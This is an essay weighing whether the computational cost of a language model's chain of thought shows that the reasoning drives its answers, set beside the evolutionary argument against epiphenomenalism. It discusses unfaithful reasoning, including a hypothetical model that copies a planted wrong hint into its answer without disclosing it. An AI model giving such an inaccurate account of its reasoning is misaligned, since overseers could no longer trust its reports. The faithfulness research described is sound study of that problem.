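# Does expensive computation in a model imply that its reasoning drives its outputs?

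## What the question asks and how it can be answered

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time. Many models now write out some reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before their final answer. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought first, usually by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reasoning can be far longer than the answer, which may be a single number. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote an average of 8,793 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per competition mathematics problem, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used under 7,000 tokens on simple problems and over 18,000 on the hardest.

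The chain of thought could be an *epiphenomenon*, something that a process causes but that has no effect on the outcome in question. The argument against this is that the model uses computation to generate every one of those tokens, so the reasoning must be producing the answer. Philosophers have argued over a similar inference since the nineteenth century. Epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain causes conscious experiences but that these have no physical effects. Thomas Huxley compared them to a steam whistle, and William James, who was hostile to the view, described them as a traveller's shadow. One standing objection is that evolution would not have produced something that takes so many resources and is useless.

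### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model generates text in a short loop, which *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) sets out step by step. A program first splits the prompt into tokens. The network then runs once over the sequence, in what is called a *forward pass*, and scores every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule picks a token based on the scores, the program appends it to the sequence, and the next forward pass runs on the longer sequence. The loop repeats until the network produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

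A model generates a chain of thought through the same loop as any other text, but the chain's position before the answer matters. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with a template that called for the reasoning first, inside one pair of tags, and then the answer, inside another. When the network computes the first token of the answer, its input therefore contains both the prompt and the whole chain of thought. Later passes can use the written reasoning, but nothing in the loop forces them to, and Boman notes that they may ignore it.

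*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the hypotenuse is the square root of 169, which is 13, then adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. The final pass may have used the written 13. But this triangle is one of the most familiar in mathematics teaching, and a network trained on it often enough might have had 30 available from the start. The derivation would then have played no part in producing the answer, even though the text would look the same.

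### What a token costs

There is a simple rule for the cost of a forward pass. Each parameter (a number that training has adjusted) that takes part in the pass contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains, so a token costs about two operations per active parameter. "Active" matters because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion. For 5,000 tokens of reasoning:

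2 × 37 billion = 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token

7.4 × 10^10 × 5,000 = 3.7 × 10^14 operations

A three-token answer would add about 2.2 × 10^11, so the reasoning takes well over a thousand times as much computation as the answer.

The rule is approximate. It leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a pass uses earlier tokens, and attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) adds a term for attention that is proportional to the number of tokens so far, so the five-thousandth token takes somewhat more computation than the first. Some newer models also use more computation to write a token than to read one. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) puts DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 8 billion active parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. For a fixed model, though, the computation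 used for reasoning is close to proportional to the number of reasoning tokens, and *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) treats the two as interchangeable measures.

This arithmetic does not depend on what the tokens mean. In the triangle example, "therefore" takes about as much computation as "13". A paragraph that repeats the previous one takes slightly more than the original did, because it comes later. Du, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Token Cost?*, measured how much of this computation a smaller model could have replaced. They took correct responses by a model with 72 billion parameters, on two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark, and had smaller models predict each next token from the correct text before it. A model with half a billion parameters predicted 92–95% of the tokens correctly, although the large model had used its full computation for every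 token.

The 92–95% of tokens that were easy to predict may still matter to everything after them. When the half-billion-parameter model had to write whole responses by itself, its accuracy fell 54 percentage points below the large model's. But the measurement does show that the amount of computation spent on a token doesn't indicate how hard the token was to produce. The total length of the reasoning is also a poor guide to difficulty. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) tested models on mazes and found that reasoning length correlated with maze difficulty only when the mazes resembled those in the training data.

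### What it means for the reasoning to contribute

If cost cannot settle whether the text matters, something else has to, and the obvious candidate is correlation. Good reasoning tends to come before good answers. But a third thing may be causing both:

```
         M
       ↗
     P
       ↘
         O
```

Here P causes both M and the outcome O, and M causes nothing. The standard example is a falling barometer (M) and a storm (O), both caused by low atmospheric pressure (P). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) uses it against the view that experiences obviously cause actions. It may be true that if the barometer had not fallen, there would have been no storm, because a steady barometer would have meant steady pressure. So a true statement of the form "without M, no O" does not show that M causes O. In a language model, P would be whatever happens inside the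 network as it processes the prompt, M the chain of thought, and O the answer. "If the model had not written a correct derivation, it would not have answered correctly" could likewise be true because P caused both the derivation and the answer.

The remedy is to stop observing M and start setting it. Suppose storms come on 10% of all days, but on 60% of days when the barometer falls. If someone now moves the needle by hand, on days picked at random, storms will follow on 10% of those days. Moving the needle has cut the arrow from P to M, and the association goes with it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this with a "do" operator. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, observing the fall changes the probability of a storm, but setting it does not:

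P(storm | fall) ≠ P(storm)

P(storm | do(fall)) = P(storm)

The *causal contribution* of a chain of thought is how much the answer would change if someone removed or altered the text and kept everything else the same. With the prompt fixed, it is the difference between the probabilities of each answer under do(text 1) and under do(text 2). Language models are unusually well suited to this test because an experimenter can stop generation, edit the text and let the model continue from the edited version, whereas nobody knows how to change an experience without changing the brain.

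Clean interventions are still difficult to make. The philosopher James Woodward requires that an intervention on a cause not affect the outcome by any other route. A drug trial without a placebo group breaks this rule, since taking a pill may help patients even if the drug does nothing. Editing a model's reasoning carries a similar risk, because the network may respond to how unusual the text is rather than to its logic. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, ran a pilot test on 335 wordier rewrites of reasoning text. The target model rejected the first token of every rewrite as one it would not have generated, even when the same network had produced the rewrite under a different prompt. Interventions can also miss a real effect. If removing a step leaves the answer unchanged, the step may have been unused, or the network may have switched to a second route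 that it had not needed before.

### Three claims inside one phrase

"The reasoning drives the output" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

The *computation claim* is that the model would answer differently if it had to answer immediately, without the extra forward passes. The *content claim* is that different reasoning of the same length would lead to a different answer. The *report claim* is that the reasoning text accurately describes what determined the answer.

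*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that some large models do better on certain problems after writing only dots, so extra computation can help even when the text has no content. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, suggests that the meaning of the steps may be secondary to the computing time they provide. That looks too strong as a general rule. Wang and Reid sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired shorter responses with longer ones that followed the same plan but had at least 50% more tokens. For 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer responses were 0.5 percentage points less accurate on a standard set of mathematics problems, so the extra length did not help. In the models where length did help, the successful extra text tended to contain checking, and plain elaboration made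 no difference. This is evidence against length alone being the source of the benefit, though the study compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning, not with no reasoning.

The content of a model's written reasoning can also affect its answer even when that reasoning misreports how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues add a wrong hint to the triangle problem, saying that the three sides sum to 32 cm. A model might copy the 32 into its last step and then answer 32 cm without mentioning the hint. The written step may well have influenced the answer, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the model had made an addition error.

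The report claim concerns *faithfulness*, meaning how accurately a chain of thought reflects what determined the model's answer. Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four requirements. The steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would make a difference. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning. The account must be complete, leaving out no critical cause. And the reasoning must be sound by the normal standards of logic or law. They concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a true account of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning. A chain of thought must get the causally important parts right, but they do not require it to record every internal operation.

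Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the same distinctions in terms of paths. Reasoning is faithful when all the information in the prompt that bears on the answer reaches it through the chain of thought, and unfaithful when some of that information bypasses the chain of thought. They point out that a chain of thought can contain enough to predict the answer without causing it, and that it can be necessary for the answer and still omit part of the prompt that mattered. They also stress that no one can establish necessity by reading transcripts, because doing so requires changing the text and observing what happens to the answer.

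A chain of thought could in principle accurately reflect the process that produces an answer without influencing the answer, much as a barometer measures the pressure that brings a storm without helping to cause it. By the criteria of Barez and colleagues, it would not be a faithful explanation, because the answer would not depend on it, but a reader might still learn from it.

### The inference from cost, and how to check it

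Set out in full, the inference runs as follows.

1. A long chain of thought costs a great deal of computation.
2. Training removes from a model whatever is costly and earns no reward.
3. After training, the model still writes long chains of thought.
4. So the chain of thought earns reward.
5. A chain of thought can earn reward only by changing the answer.
6. So the chain of thought drives the answer.
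7. So a reader of the chain of thought can see why the model gave its answer.

Premises 1 and 3 are safe to assume for the models at issue. The argument depends mostly on premise 2. The company that runs a model pays for chips and electricity, and the premise assumes that this expense somehow lowers the network's reward during training. Premise 5 is not quite true as stated, because R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for correct format. The format reward required only that the reasoning appear between its tags, whatever its content. A few words would have been enough, so this reward may explain why the model produces a chain of thought at all, but not why the chain is thousands of tokens long.

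Even if both premises are granted, step 6 shows at most that writing the text helped on average, because training rewards what works over a great many problems. The text may still have done nothing for the particular answer the reader is looking at. The computation claim would be enough to make this conclusion about the average true, but step 7 needs the report claim, which nothing earlier in the argument establishes.

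Boman proposes comparing a model's direct answer with its answers after four kinds of text: its own reasoning, a correct text inserted by the experimenter, the same text with a small error, and irrelevant text of equal length. The irrelevant text tests for the effect of computation, and the small error tests for the effect of content. None of these comparisons tests whether the text is a true report.

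A full examination of the inference has to begin earlier, with selection itself, because cost is evidence of usefulness only where something would have removed a useless cost. The checks, in order, are these:

1. Can selection remove a useless cost of this kind on its own, or does the cost come attached to something useful?
2. Did training make the model pay for its tokens, for instance through a *length penalty*, a part of the reward that makes longer chains of thought score worse?
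3. When tokens do carry a price, which text disappears, and does accuracy survive?
4. Does the answer change if an experimenter cuts the reasoning short?
5. Does it change if the experimenter alters or deletes a single step?
6. Does text with no information about the problem help as much as the reasoning does?
7. Are there tasks that the model cannot do at all without writing the steps down?
8. Where the text does affect the answer, does it also disclose what else affected it?

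## The argument from natural selection against epiphenomenalism

The best-known statement of epiphenomenalism is Thomas Huxley's 1874 Belfast lecture, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*. Much of his evidence concerned animals and people who behaved intelligently while apparently unconscious. A frog that had probably lost consciousness along with the higher parts of its brain could still walk, hop and swim. A patient of a Dr Mesnet fell into abnormal states in which he noticed very little, and in one of them he wrote a letter on a pile of paper. Whenever someone pulled away the top sheet, he continued on the next. When he finished, the sheet in front of him held only his signature, but he went back to the top and made corrections where the missing words would have been.

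Huxley admitted that nobody could prove this man was unconscious, but he saw no evidence that conscious states ever cause the brain changes that move muscles. He applied the steam-whistle comparison to animals first and then extended it to humans, arguing that the feeling of willing an act is only a sign of the brain state that causes the act. His evidence doesn't establish this conclusion, because a frog that hops without consciousness shows only that hopping doesn't require it. Consciousness might still affect the behavior of a frog that has it. A better reason for epiphenomenalism, and the one the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as central, is the principle that any physical event with a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. If experiences are not physical, they are then not needed to cause any such event.

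The evolutionary objection may be older than the lecture. Philosophers often trace it to the second edition of Herbert Spencer's *The Principles of Psychology* (1870), according to *How strong is the evolutionary argument against epiphenomenalism?* (Besedin, 2016). William James credited Spencer with part of it in *Are We Automata?* (1879) and reused the material in his own *Principles of Psychology* (1890). Spencer was also one of James's targets, according to *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* (Klein, 2019). The biologist George Romanes may have reached the argument independently in 1882, and the philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles revived it in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977).

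These writers used two arguments that are easy to confuse. The *existence version* starts from the fact that consciousness exists. The *matching version* starts from the fact that pleasure mostly goes with what helps us and pain with what harms us.

### The existence version

James observed that consciousness seems to have developed gradually through the animal series, as useful organs do. A mere passenger would be useless, so if consciousness has a use, the passenger theory is wrong. Popper made the point more bluntly in 1978, in a passage that Mørch quotes in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* (2017): "If Huxley had been right, mind would be useless." In that case, he thought, it could not have evolved. The argument has two premises:

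1. Consciousness evolved by natural selection.
2. Natural selection can favour a trait only if the trait has effects that bear on survival or reproduction.
3. So consciousness has such effects, and epiphenomenalism is false.

There is little reason to doubt premise 2. Klein calls this part of James's case uncontroversial, and epiphenomenalists' usual reply does not dispute it. Premise 1, however, is ambiguous. It can mean that selection favoured consciousness because of what consciousness did, or only that consciousness arose while selection was favouring something else. The conclusion follows only from the first reading, which epiphenomenalists reject.

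The standard reply is that selection favoured the neural causes of experience, and experience came with them as a by-product. Neurons cause behaviour by controlling muscles. An animal whose neurons detect tissue damage and trigger withdrawal will tend to leave more offspring than an animal without them. If the activity of those neurons also causes pain, pain will spread through the population along with the neurons, whether or not it has any effects. According to Mørch, the philosopher C. D. Broad anticipated this reply in 1925, and Frank Jackson made it explicit in 1982.

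Some epiphenomenalists also argue that, since the neural causes are sufficient, there is no remaining effect for selection to act on. This argument assumes that physical events always have sufficient physical causes, which an *interactionist*, who thinks non-physical experiences and the brain affect each other, will reject. But the reply does not need this argument, because the existence version fails if consciousness could have spread as a by-product.

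James saw that his case would be stronger if he could say what consciousness is for. He wrote that the lower parts of the nervous system respond to a stimulus in a fixed way, whereas the human cerebrum is so sensitive to slight influences that its response is like a throw of dice. Consciousness would be useful if it loaded the dice in the animal's favour. As evidence, he noted that people are intensely conscious when they hesitate, for instance before a dangerous leap, and barely conscious of what they do by habit.

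We would expect this if consciousness helped to settle uncertain cases, but also if the neural work of settling them caused vivid experience as a side effect, so the observation does not favour either view. James considered a similar objection, that attention merely follows the strongest nervous activity. He answered that we often struggle to escape a tedious tune that the brain keeps forcing on us. This answer is weak because the struggle could be nervous activity too. He also conceded that the cerebrum, though unstable, might act appropriately on average without help from consciousness.

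Besedin concludes that the strong form of the argument fails because nobody can show empirically that consciousness itself mattered to selection. On this account, the argument supports only a preference between theories. Epiphenomenalism keeps the principle that physical events have sufficient physical causes but gives up the evolutionary importance of consciousness, so a theory that kept both would be better.

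### The matching version

Starvation, suffocation, burns and wounds are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. James took from Spencer the idea that natural selection explains this, since an animal that enjoyed suffocating would hold its head under water and die within minutes. But this explanation works only if feelings affect behavior. If they didn't, James saw no reason why burning couldn't be delightful and breathing agonizing.

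Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, sets this out in steps. He does not think it refutes epiphenomenalism, but he calls it formidable. Slightly simplified, the steps are:

1. For the most part, what benefits us is pleasant and what harms us is unpleasant.
2. If pleasantness and unpleasantness had no effects on behaviour, nothing would explain this fit.
3. If they do have effects on behaviour, natural selection can explain it.
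4. So the hypothesis that pleasures and pains have effects is better than the hypothesis that they have none.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so it cannot prove its conclusion in the way the existence version was supposed to. It is nevertheless harder to answer. Consider an animal near a fire, and assume that pain, if it does anything, makes animals withdraw, and that pleasure makes them stay:

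| | If feelings affect behaviour | If feelings do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Burning hurts | The animal withdraws and lives | The animal withdraws and lives |
| Burning is pleasant | The animal stays and dies | The animal withdraws and lives |

Natural selection removes animals that enjoy being burned only if feelings affect behaviour. If feelings have no effect, those animals survive as well as any others, because their neurons pull them out of the fire regardless. Treating pain as a by-product of neural activity therefore explains why a burned animal feels something, but not why the feeling is pain rather than pleasure.

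The matching version also doesn't depend on consciousness using energy, since the fit between pain and harm would need explaining just as much if pain used none. An argument based on the energy consciousness uses is easier to challenge, because it loses its force if the experience takes no energy beyond what is used by neurons the animal needs anyway.

Pleasure usually accompanies what benefits us and pain what harms us, but there are exceptions. James knew that many people enjoy getting drunk, which is bad for them, and answered that the exceptions concern experiences that are not vital or not universal. He borrowed the physiologist Fick's remark that if rivers ran with alcohol, either everyone would hate it or our nerves would have adapted to drinking it safely.

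Mørch argues that the reason to look for an explanation of the fit, rather than put it down to luck, is that other arrangements seem just as likely in advance. Pain and pleasure could have been swapped, for example, or pain could have gone with neutral things such as seeing colours. The fit is also fortunate for us, but that is no reason to look for an explanation, since chance produces fortunate results too. Nor can we explain the fit by saying that we could only have found ourselves in a world that has it. That kind of reasoning may explain why we observe a universe that permits life, but animals with swapped feelings would still be alive and conscious, and could notice that their feelings were swapped.

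James also considered a possible reply in a footnote about breathing. We hardly feel our breathing until something blocks it, and then we feel agony. An epiphenomenalist could say that this agony, like other feelings, is only a symptom of blocked nervous discharge. James answered that hunger and the need for sleep are not tied to a motor discharge in this way, and that breathing might have become automatic over generations under the guidance of feeling. The second answer relied on the inheritance of acquired habits, which he said naturalists of his time generally believed in, but which biology has since abandoned as a general mechanism. His point about hunger is better, but it shows only that blocked discharge does not cause some feelings, which could still be symptoms of something else in the brain.

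### Whether the feelings look like products of selection

Klein thinks people who give the usual by-product reply underestimate James, who knew about by-products and had ways of recognising them. James's example was the morbid fear of heights, which varies enormously from person to person and does more harm than good in an animal well built for climbing. He therefore judged it an accidental peculiarity of the nervous system, like seasickness or the love of music.

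Klein picks out three features that distinguish the pleasures and pains of basic survival. These pleasures and pains are natively patterned, meaning that we inherit their distribution. They are systematically linked to the brain states that register benefit and harm. They are also universal among humans. A taste for loud music varies, but nearly everyone in any culture finds a broken limb worse than a pulled hair.

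Klein connects these features with two signs that biologists still use to identify adaptations, complexity and precision. Birds have an elaborate structure called the pecten in front of the retina, and biologists took it to be an adaptation long before they had a good account of its function, because they know of no process except natural selection that produces such complexity. Klein finds comparable complexity in the stable ranking of human pains and in their range, which the Victorian writer Grant Allen catalogued from chapped lips to gallstones. As an example of precision, the Australian triggerplant has a column that swings up and dabs pollen on a visiting insect, which works only if the column and petals have the right dimensions. Klein argues that brain states produce feelings with similar precision, since greater harm generally hurts more and low sodium brings on a craving for salt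 in particular.

These are good signs that selection shaped something, but it may have shaped only the neural states. Suppose that neurons respond more strongly to a broken leg than to a pulled hair, and that stronger responses come with more intense pain. The ranking of pains will then match the ranking of neural responses. It will be just as complex and precise even if pain has never affected anything, so its complexity needs no separate explanation. Klein objects to people who assert without argument that processes other than selection produced this precision, but a law connecting felt intensity with neural intensity would supply the missing argument.

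Such a law would explain why a broken leg produces a stronger feeling than a pulled hair, but not why the feeling is bad, which is the central puzzle. Pleasure that grew in proportion to the injury would track it just as precisely. So Klein's evidence makes it much less credible that the fit is a collection of unrelated accidents, but it doesn't show that the feelings themselves had any effect.

### What the word "pleasure" refers to

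In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epiphenomenalism, Robinson gives a two-part reply that directly addresses the badness of pain.

Neural events in the sensory systems cause feelings such as the taste of sugar. Neural events in a reward system make an animal continue or repeat whatever led to them, or else stop and avoid it. Both kinds of event affect behaviour, so selection can act on each and on how they connect. An animal whose sensory response to ripe fruit leads it to eat more will do better than one whose response leads it to avoid the fruit. Selection can therefore link useful stimuli to reward events even if feelings have no effects.

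In the second part, Robinson proposes that, in any possible world, the word "pleasure" refers to whatever conscious effect comes from the reward events that promote repetition. If that is right, useful things will mostly be pleasant because they mostly trigger those events. The same events could not produce displeasure in any possible world, because whatever they produced would count as pleasure.

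The brain plausibly has a common reward system, and this helps epiphenomenalism more than it might seem to. The view then needs only two lucky links between brain and feeling, one for reward and one for aversion, where it might otherwise need a separate link for every food and every injury.

The claim about language is less convincing. Imagine creatures who feel what we call agony whenever their reward systems promote repeating an action, such as eating. By Robinson's rule, their word "pleasure" would refer to this feeling, and they could truthfully report that eating gives them pleasure. But the rule only settles which feeling the word refers to, and doesn't explain why eating produces that feeling in them and a different one in us.

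Mørch also considers *analytic functionalism*, the view that pain is by definition whatever plays a certain causal role. She argues that if this view were true, nobody who fully grasped the concept of pain should find the fit puzzling. But most people seem to have a concept of how pain feels that is logically separate from their concept of what pain does. An epiphenomenalist can still accept the link between reward events and pleasure as a basic law of nature. The fit would then follow from that law and natural selection, but the law would have no explanation.

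### Whether effects would explain the fit

So far the burden has been on the epiphenomenalist, but the philosopher Joseph Corabi attacks the other half of the argument, that selection can explain the fit if feelings have effects. Corabi defended James against Robinson in 2008 but changed his mind in *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument* (2014). Robinson then replied on James's behalf, though he still rejected the argument.

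Corabi objects that the argument needs more than the claim that feelings have effects. In the table above, we assumed that pain makes animals withdraw. Suppose instead that pain made animals approach whatever caused it, and pleasure made them retreat. Selection would then favour animals that found food painful and fire pleasant. They would eat, avoid burns and thrive, but their feelings would be the reverse of ours. Selection explains why behaviour fits what is good for the animal. To explain why feelings fit as well, we also have to assume that pain causes avoidance, which does not follow from the claim that feelings have effects.

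A little probability makes the dispute clearer. Let *p* be the probability that pain causes avoidance and pleasure causes approach, supposing that feelings have effects. Let *q* be the probability that the neural causes of avoidance also produce pain, and the neural causes of approach also produce pleasure, supposing that feelings have none. If selection reliably fits behaviour to the animal's needs, then:

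P(fit | feelings have effects) ≈ *p*

P(fit | feelings have no effects) ≈ *q*

The fit supports the view that feelings have effects only if *p* is greater than *q*, and the strength of the support is the ratio *p*/*q*. Corabi argues that we have no reason to think *p* is greater. An interactionist can add a specific law that pain causes avoidance, which brings *p* close to 1. But an epiphenomenalist can add an equally specific law that the neural causes of avoidance also cause pain, which brings *q* close to 1 as well.

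*Physicalism*, the view that experiences are themselves physical, faces the same difficulty. A physicalist can say that pain is identical to a neural state that causes avoidance, and that this identity, if true, is necessary. But reasoning alone could not have ruled out that pain was instead the neural state that causes approach. Corabi argues that an inference to the best explanation depends on what a hypothesis gives us reason to expect, and that an identity we had no reason to expect does not help, even if it is necessary.

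Robinson accepts the objection about reversed laws and agrees that it weakens the case for physicalism, but he disagrees with Corabi about how to state the evidence. Corabi wanted to restate it as exactly as possible, as links between a particular kind of cut, a particular behaviour and a particular feeling. Robinson replies that such statements leave out what James was trying to explain, because they do not classify the cut as harmful or the feeling as unpleasant. Natural selection would lead us to expect that harmful things generally feel bad, but not that a given cut produces one exact kind of pain.

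Robinson is right about this, since we miss the fit when we describe each case separately. But this correction does not answer Corabi's objection to the premise. James's argument still shows that epiphenomenalists need to explain the fit, though it does not show that their opponents have a better explanation.

### Pain that repels because of how it feels

Mørch accepts that the argument fails as a case for physicalism or interactionism in general, but uses it to support a narrower position, her *phenomenal powers view*. On this view, pain makes us try to avoid it solely because of how it feels. No separate law has to connect the feeling with avoidance, so the reversed case that was a problem for the other views cannot arise. This makes *p* close to 1 without any extra assumption about which behaviour pain causes.

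Mørch supports this mainly with a thought experiment. Maya was born unable to feel pain and has grown up so isolated that she does not know pain leads to avoidance. Doctors cure her, and she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya could predict from this single experience that anyone who feels this will try to avoid it unless they have some other motive. By contrast, someone who sees a heavy object for the first time could not predict from its look alone how fast it will fall.

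Mørch rejects the objection that Maya's confidence is only a strong association, perhaps one that evolution built in. She argues that other strong expectations leave the alternative conceivable. We can imagine one object moving another from a distance with nothing in between, even if we find it absurd, but she says we cannot imagine a pain that attracts someone purely by how it feels.

Some people with a condition called pain asymbolia report pain that does not bother them. Mørch replies that their pain lacks the unpleasant component of normal pain, and she restricts her claim to pain that has this component. But "unpleasant" may already mean "such that one wants it to stop", which would make Maya's prediction trivial. Mørch argues that the concept contains more than a disposition, because someone who knew only that pain causes avoidance could not work out how it feels. That seems correct,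 but the concept may also include a disposition.

Even if she is right about Maya, the strength of the evidence depends on how many independent links between brain and feeling an epiphenomenalist needs. If one link for reward and one for aversion are enough, and each has an even chance of pointing the right way, then *q* is 1/4, and the fit is about four times as likely on Mørch's view. If twenty kinds of feeling each needed their own link, *q* would be (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. The even chances are only an illustration, but Robinson's reward system matters even if his account of the word "pleasure" fails, because it keeps the number of links small.

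The phenomenal powers view also has drawbacks that weigh against this support. Mørch grants that it may conflict with physicalism, because physics does not seem to describe any quality that reveals its effects in the way pain does. Combined with interactionism, it would mean that some physical events either lack a sufficient physical cause or regularly have two sufficient causes. She suggests *Russellian monism* instead, on which physics describes only what matter does, and experience, or something closely like it, is part of what matter is. Wright (2024), in *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?*, defends James but thinks Mørch's account also needs the self to have causal powers. A factor of four is weak support for a view with such large commitments, and the much larger factor applies only if the brain has no common system for reward and aversion.

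## The argument from the energy cost of consciousness

A useless trait can persist through evolution if it does an animal no harm, but it should be less likely to persist if it burns a lot of energy, because an animal without it could survive on less food. Several modern writers have used this point to strengthen James's older argument that a useless consciousness would not have evolved.

Baars (2012), in *Psycho-Biological Risks/Benefits of Consciousness*, describes drawbacks of consciousness. The experiences that people can report depend on the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. Together they form a very large system that uses a lot of energy. People can also be conscious of very little at any moment, which can be fatal in traffic or when a predator ambushes them.

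In *On the Necessity of Consciousness for Sophisticated Human Action*, Baumeister, Lau and colleagues (2018) use these costs to argue against epiphenomenalism. They find it implausible that natural selection would have favoured "such a costly adaptation" unless it brought large benefits to the individual and the group. In *The Evolution of Consciousness*, Bidner and Francois argue more bluntly that inner experience shouldn't exist if it is costly and doesn't help an organism survive or reproduce.

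Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, grant that consciousness does not obviously have a biological function. But they note that evolution has produced brain systems that use a lot of energy and are closely linked to conscious sensing, and they take this as support for the view that consciousness helps animals survive and reproduce.

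### From expensive brains to useful experience

The word "adaptation" already contains the conclusion. Biologists use it for a trait that selection favoured because of its effects, so an adaptation must have brought some benefit, whether it was costly or cheap. In more neutral terms, the argument runs:

1. The brain systems that produce consciousness use a great deal of energy.
2. Natural selection tends to remove whatever uses energy and brings no benefit.
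3. These systems have lasted a very long time, about 200 million years in mammals by Baars's count.
4. So these systems bring some benefit.
5. So consciousness brings some benefit.

An epiphenomenalist can accept everything up to step 4. The cortex and thalamus process sights and sounds and help to plan movements, and nobody doubts that this is useful. Step 5 moves from the brain systems to the experience that comes with them, and the energy figures do not support that move. To support it, we would need to know how much energy the experience adds:

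cost of experience = E(behaviour with experience) − E(same behaviour without experience)

Nobody has measured the second term. In *The function(s) of consciousness revisited*, Lacalli (2026) points out that for each supposed function of consciousness, a non-conscious mechanism could conceivably produce the same behaviour at the same metabolic cost, which would make the difference zero. Anyone who argues from cost therefore has to show that the difference is positive. Lacalli does not endorse epiphenomenalism, and he thinks conscious vision may do something that no non-conscious mechanism could match.

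Pennartz and colleagues try to close the gap by proposing a function for consciousness. They describe it as a quickly updated survey of the animal's body and surroundings that combines the senses. Reflexes and habits don't require this survey, because a single stimulus can trigger them. But the researchers argue that if neurons did all their work without producing the survey, animals would find it extremely difficult to make decisions that depend on many things at once, such as effort, risk, obstacles and the behaviour of other animals.

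This is a good argument that the survey is useful, but a weaker one that experience is, because neurons might build and use the survey while the feeling that came with it did nothing. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the same point with Baars, asking why such functions are "felt, rather than just done". Pennartz and colleagues concede that neither goal-directed behaviour nor learning from an internal model of the world strictly requires consciousness. By this stage, their argument no longer involves the energy the brain uses.

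Baumeister and colleagues also summarise experimental evidence that isn't about energy use. People who practised a skill in their heads performed it better afterwards, and people who consciously formed a specific intention to do something were more likely to do it. These experiments are better evidence than energy figures because they are interventions. But the interventions change the brain as well as the experience, and Baumeister and colleagues accept that the two are confounded.

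### The argument from complexity

Nichols and Grantham (2000), in *Adaptive complexity and phenomenal consciousness*, argue that consciousness has a costly structure of its own. Biologists often recognise an adaptation by how well its parts serve its function, as the lens and retina of an eye serve vision. That method would beg the question here, because the function of consciousness is in dispute. But biologists can sometimes recognise an adaptation from its structure alone, as with the pecten in birds' eyes. Nichols and Grantham's main example is the lateral line of fish, a system of channels and sense organs along the body, connected to a nerve in a precise, regular arrangement. Biologists inferred that it must be useful before they discovered that it detects currents, pressure waves and low-frequency sounds.

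The inference depends partly on the energy needed to build such a structure and connect it correctly, because of which a useless one should decay over time. Hagfish seem to confirm this. They spend much of their lives buried in clay or silt, where little water flows past the skin. One group has lost the lateral line completely, while another, which may spend less time in burrows, sometimes retains a reduced version.

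Nichols and Grantham find a similar structure in consciousness. People with *blindsight*, which results from damage to the visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can guess accurately what is there. Some patients deny feeling a touch on the hand but guess correctly about it, and a comparable condition has been reported in hearing. In each case the information reaches the brain without becoming conscious, while the patient's other senses work normally. Nichols and Grantham infer that many separate channels feed into a single system, much as the organs of the lateral line feed into its nerve. The channels must use energy, so they should have decayed if the system did nothing.

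The argument's proponents anticipate the obvious reply that the complexity might belong to the system that makes information available for reasoning, action and speech, and that consciousness might merely inherit it. They answer that a critic would have to show that this system is separate from the one for consciousness. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015), in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, respond that the critic needs no second system. An unconscious system could combine information from the senses, and experience could be a by-product of that system with no machinery of its own.

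Nichols and Grantham themselves describe a patient with a condition that makes people behave as though half of their visual field were missing. Researchers showed her pictures of two houses, one of which had flames on the side she ignored. She said the houses were identical, but when asked which she would rather live in, she reliably chose the one that was not on fire. This suggests that the brain can interpret a scene and guide a choice without the relevant experience. Blindsight likewise shows that damage can keep information from whatever produces a patient's reports, but it does not show that the channels exist for the sake of experience rather than for the neural activity that comes with it.

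Nichols and Grantham also set aside, in a footnote, the stricter kind of epiphenomenalism, on which consciousness doesn't affect what people say about it. Huxley's view was of this kind, because he denied that consciousness moves muscles, and speech needs muscles. Better evidence would be a comparison like the one with hagfish, showing that related species lost consciousness once it stopped being useful. Nichols and Grantham concede that biologists cannot make this comparison, because they have no good test for which species are conscious.

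### What the energy measurements compare

An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, or roughly 20 watts. This energy supports everything the brain does, including controlling breathing and keeping cells alive. Between a quarter and a half of it is used for basic upkeep and keeping cells electrically charged, according to *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* (Schölvinck, Howarth and Attwell, 2008).

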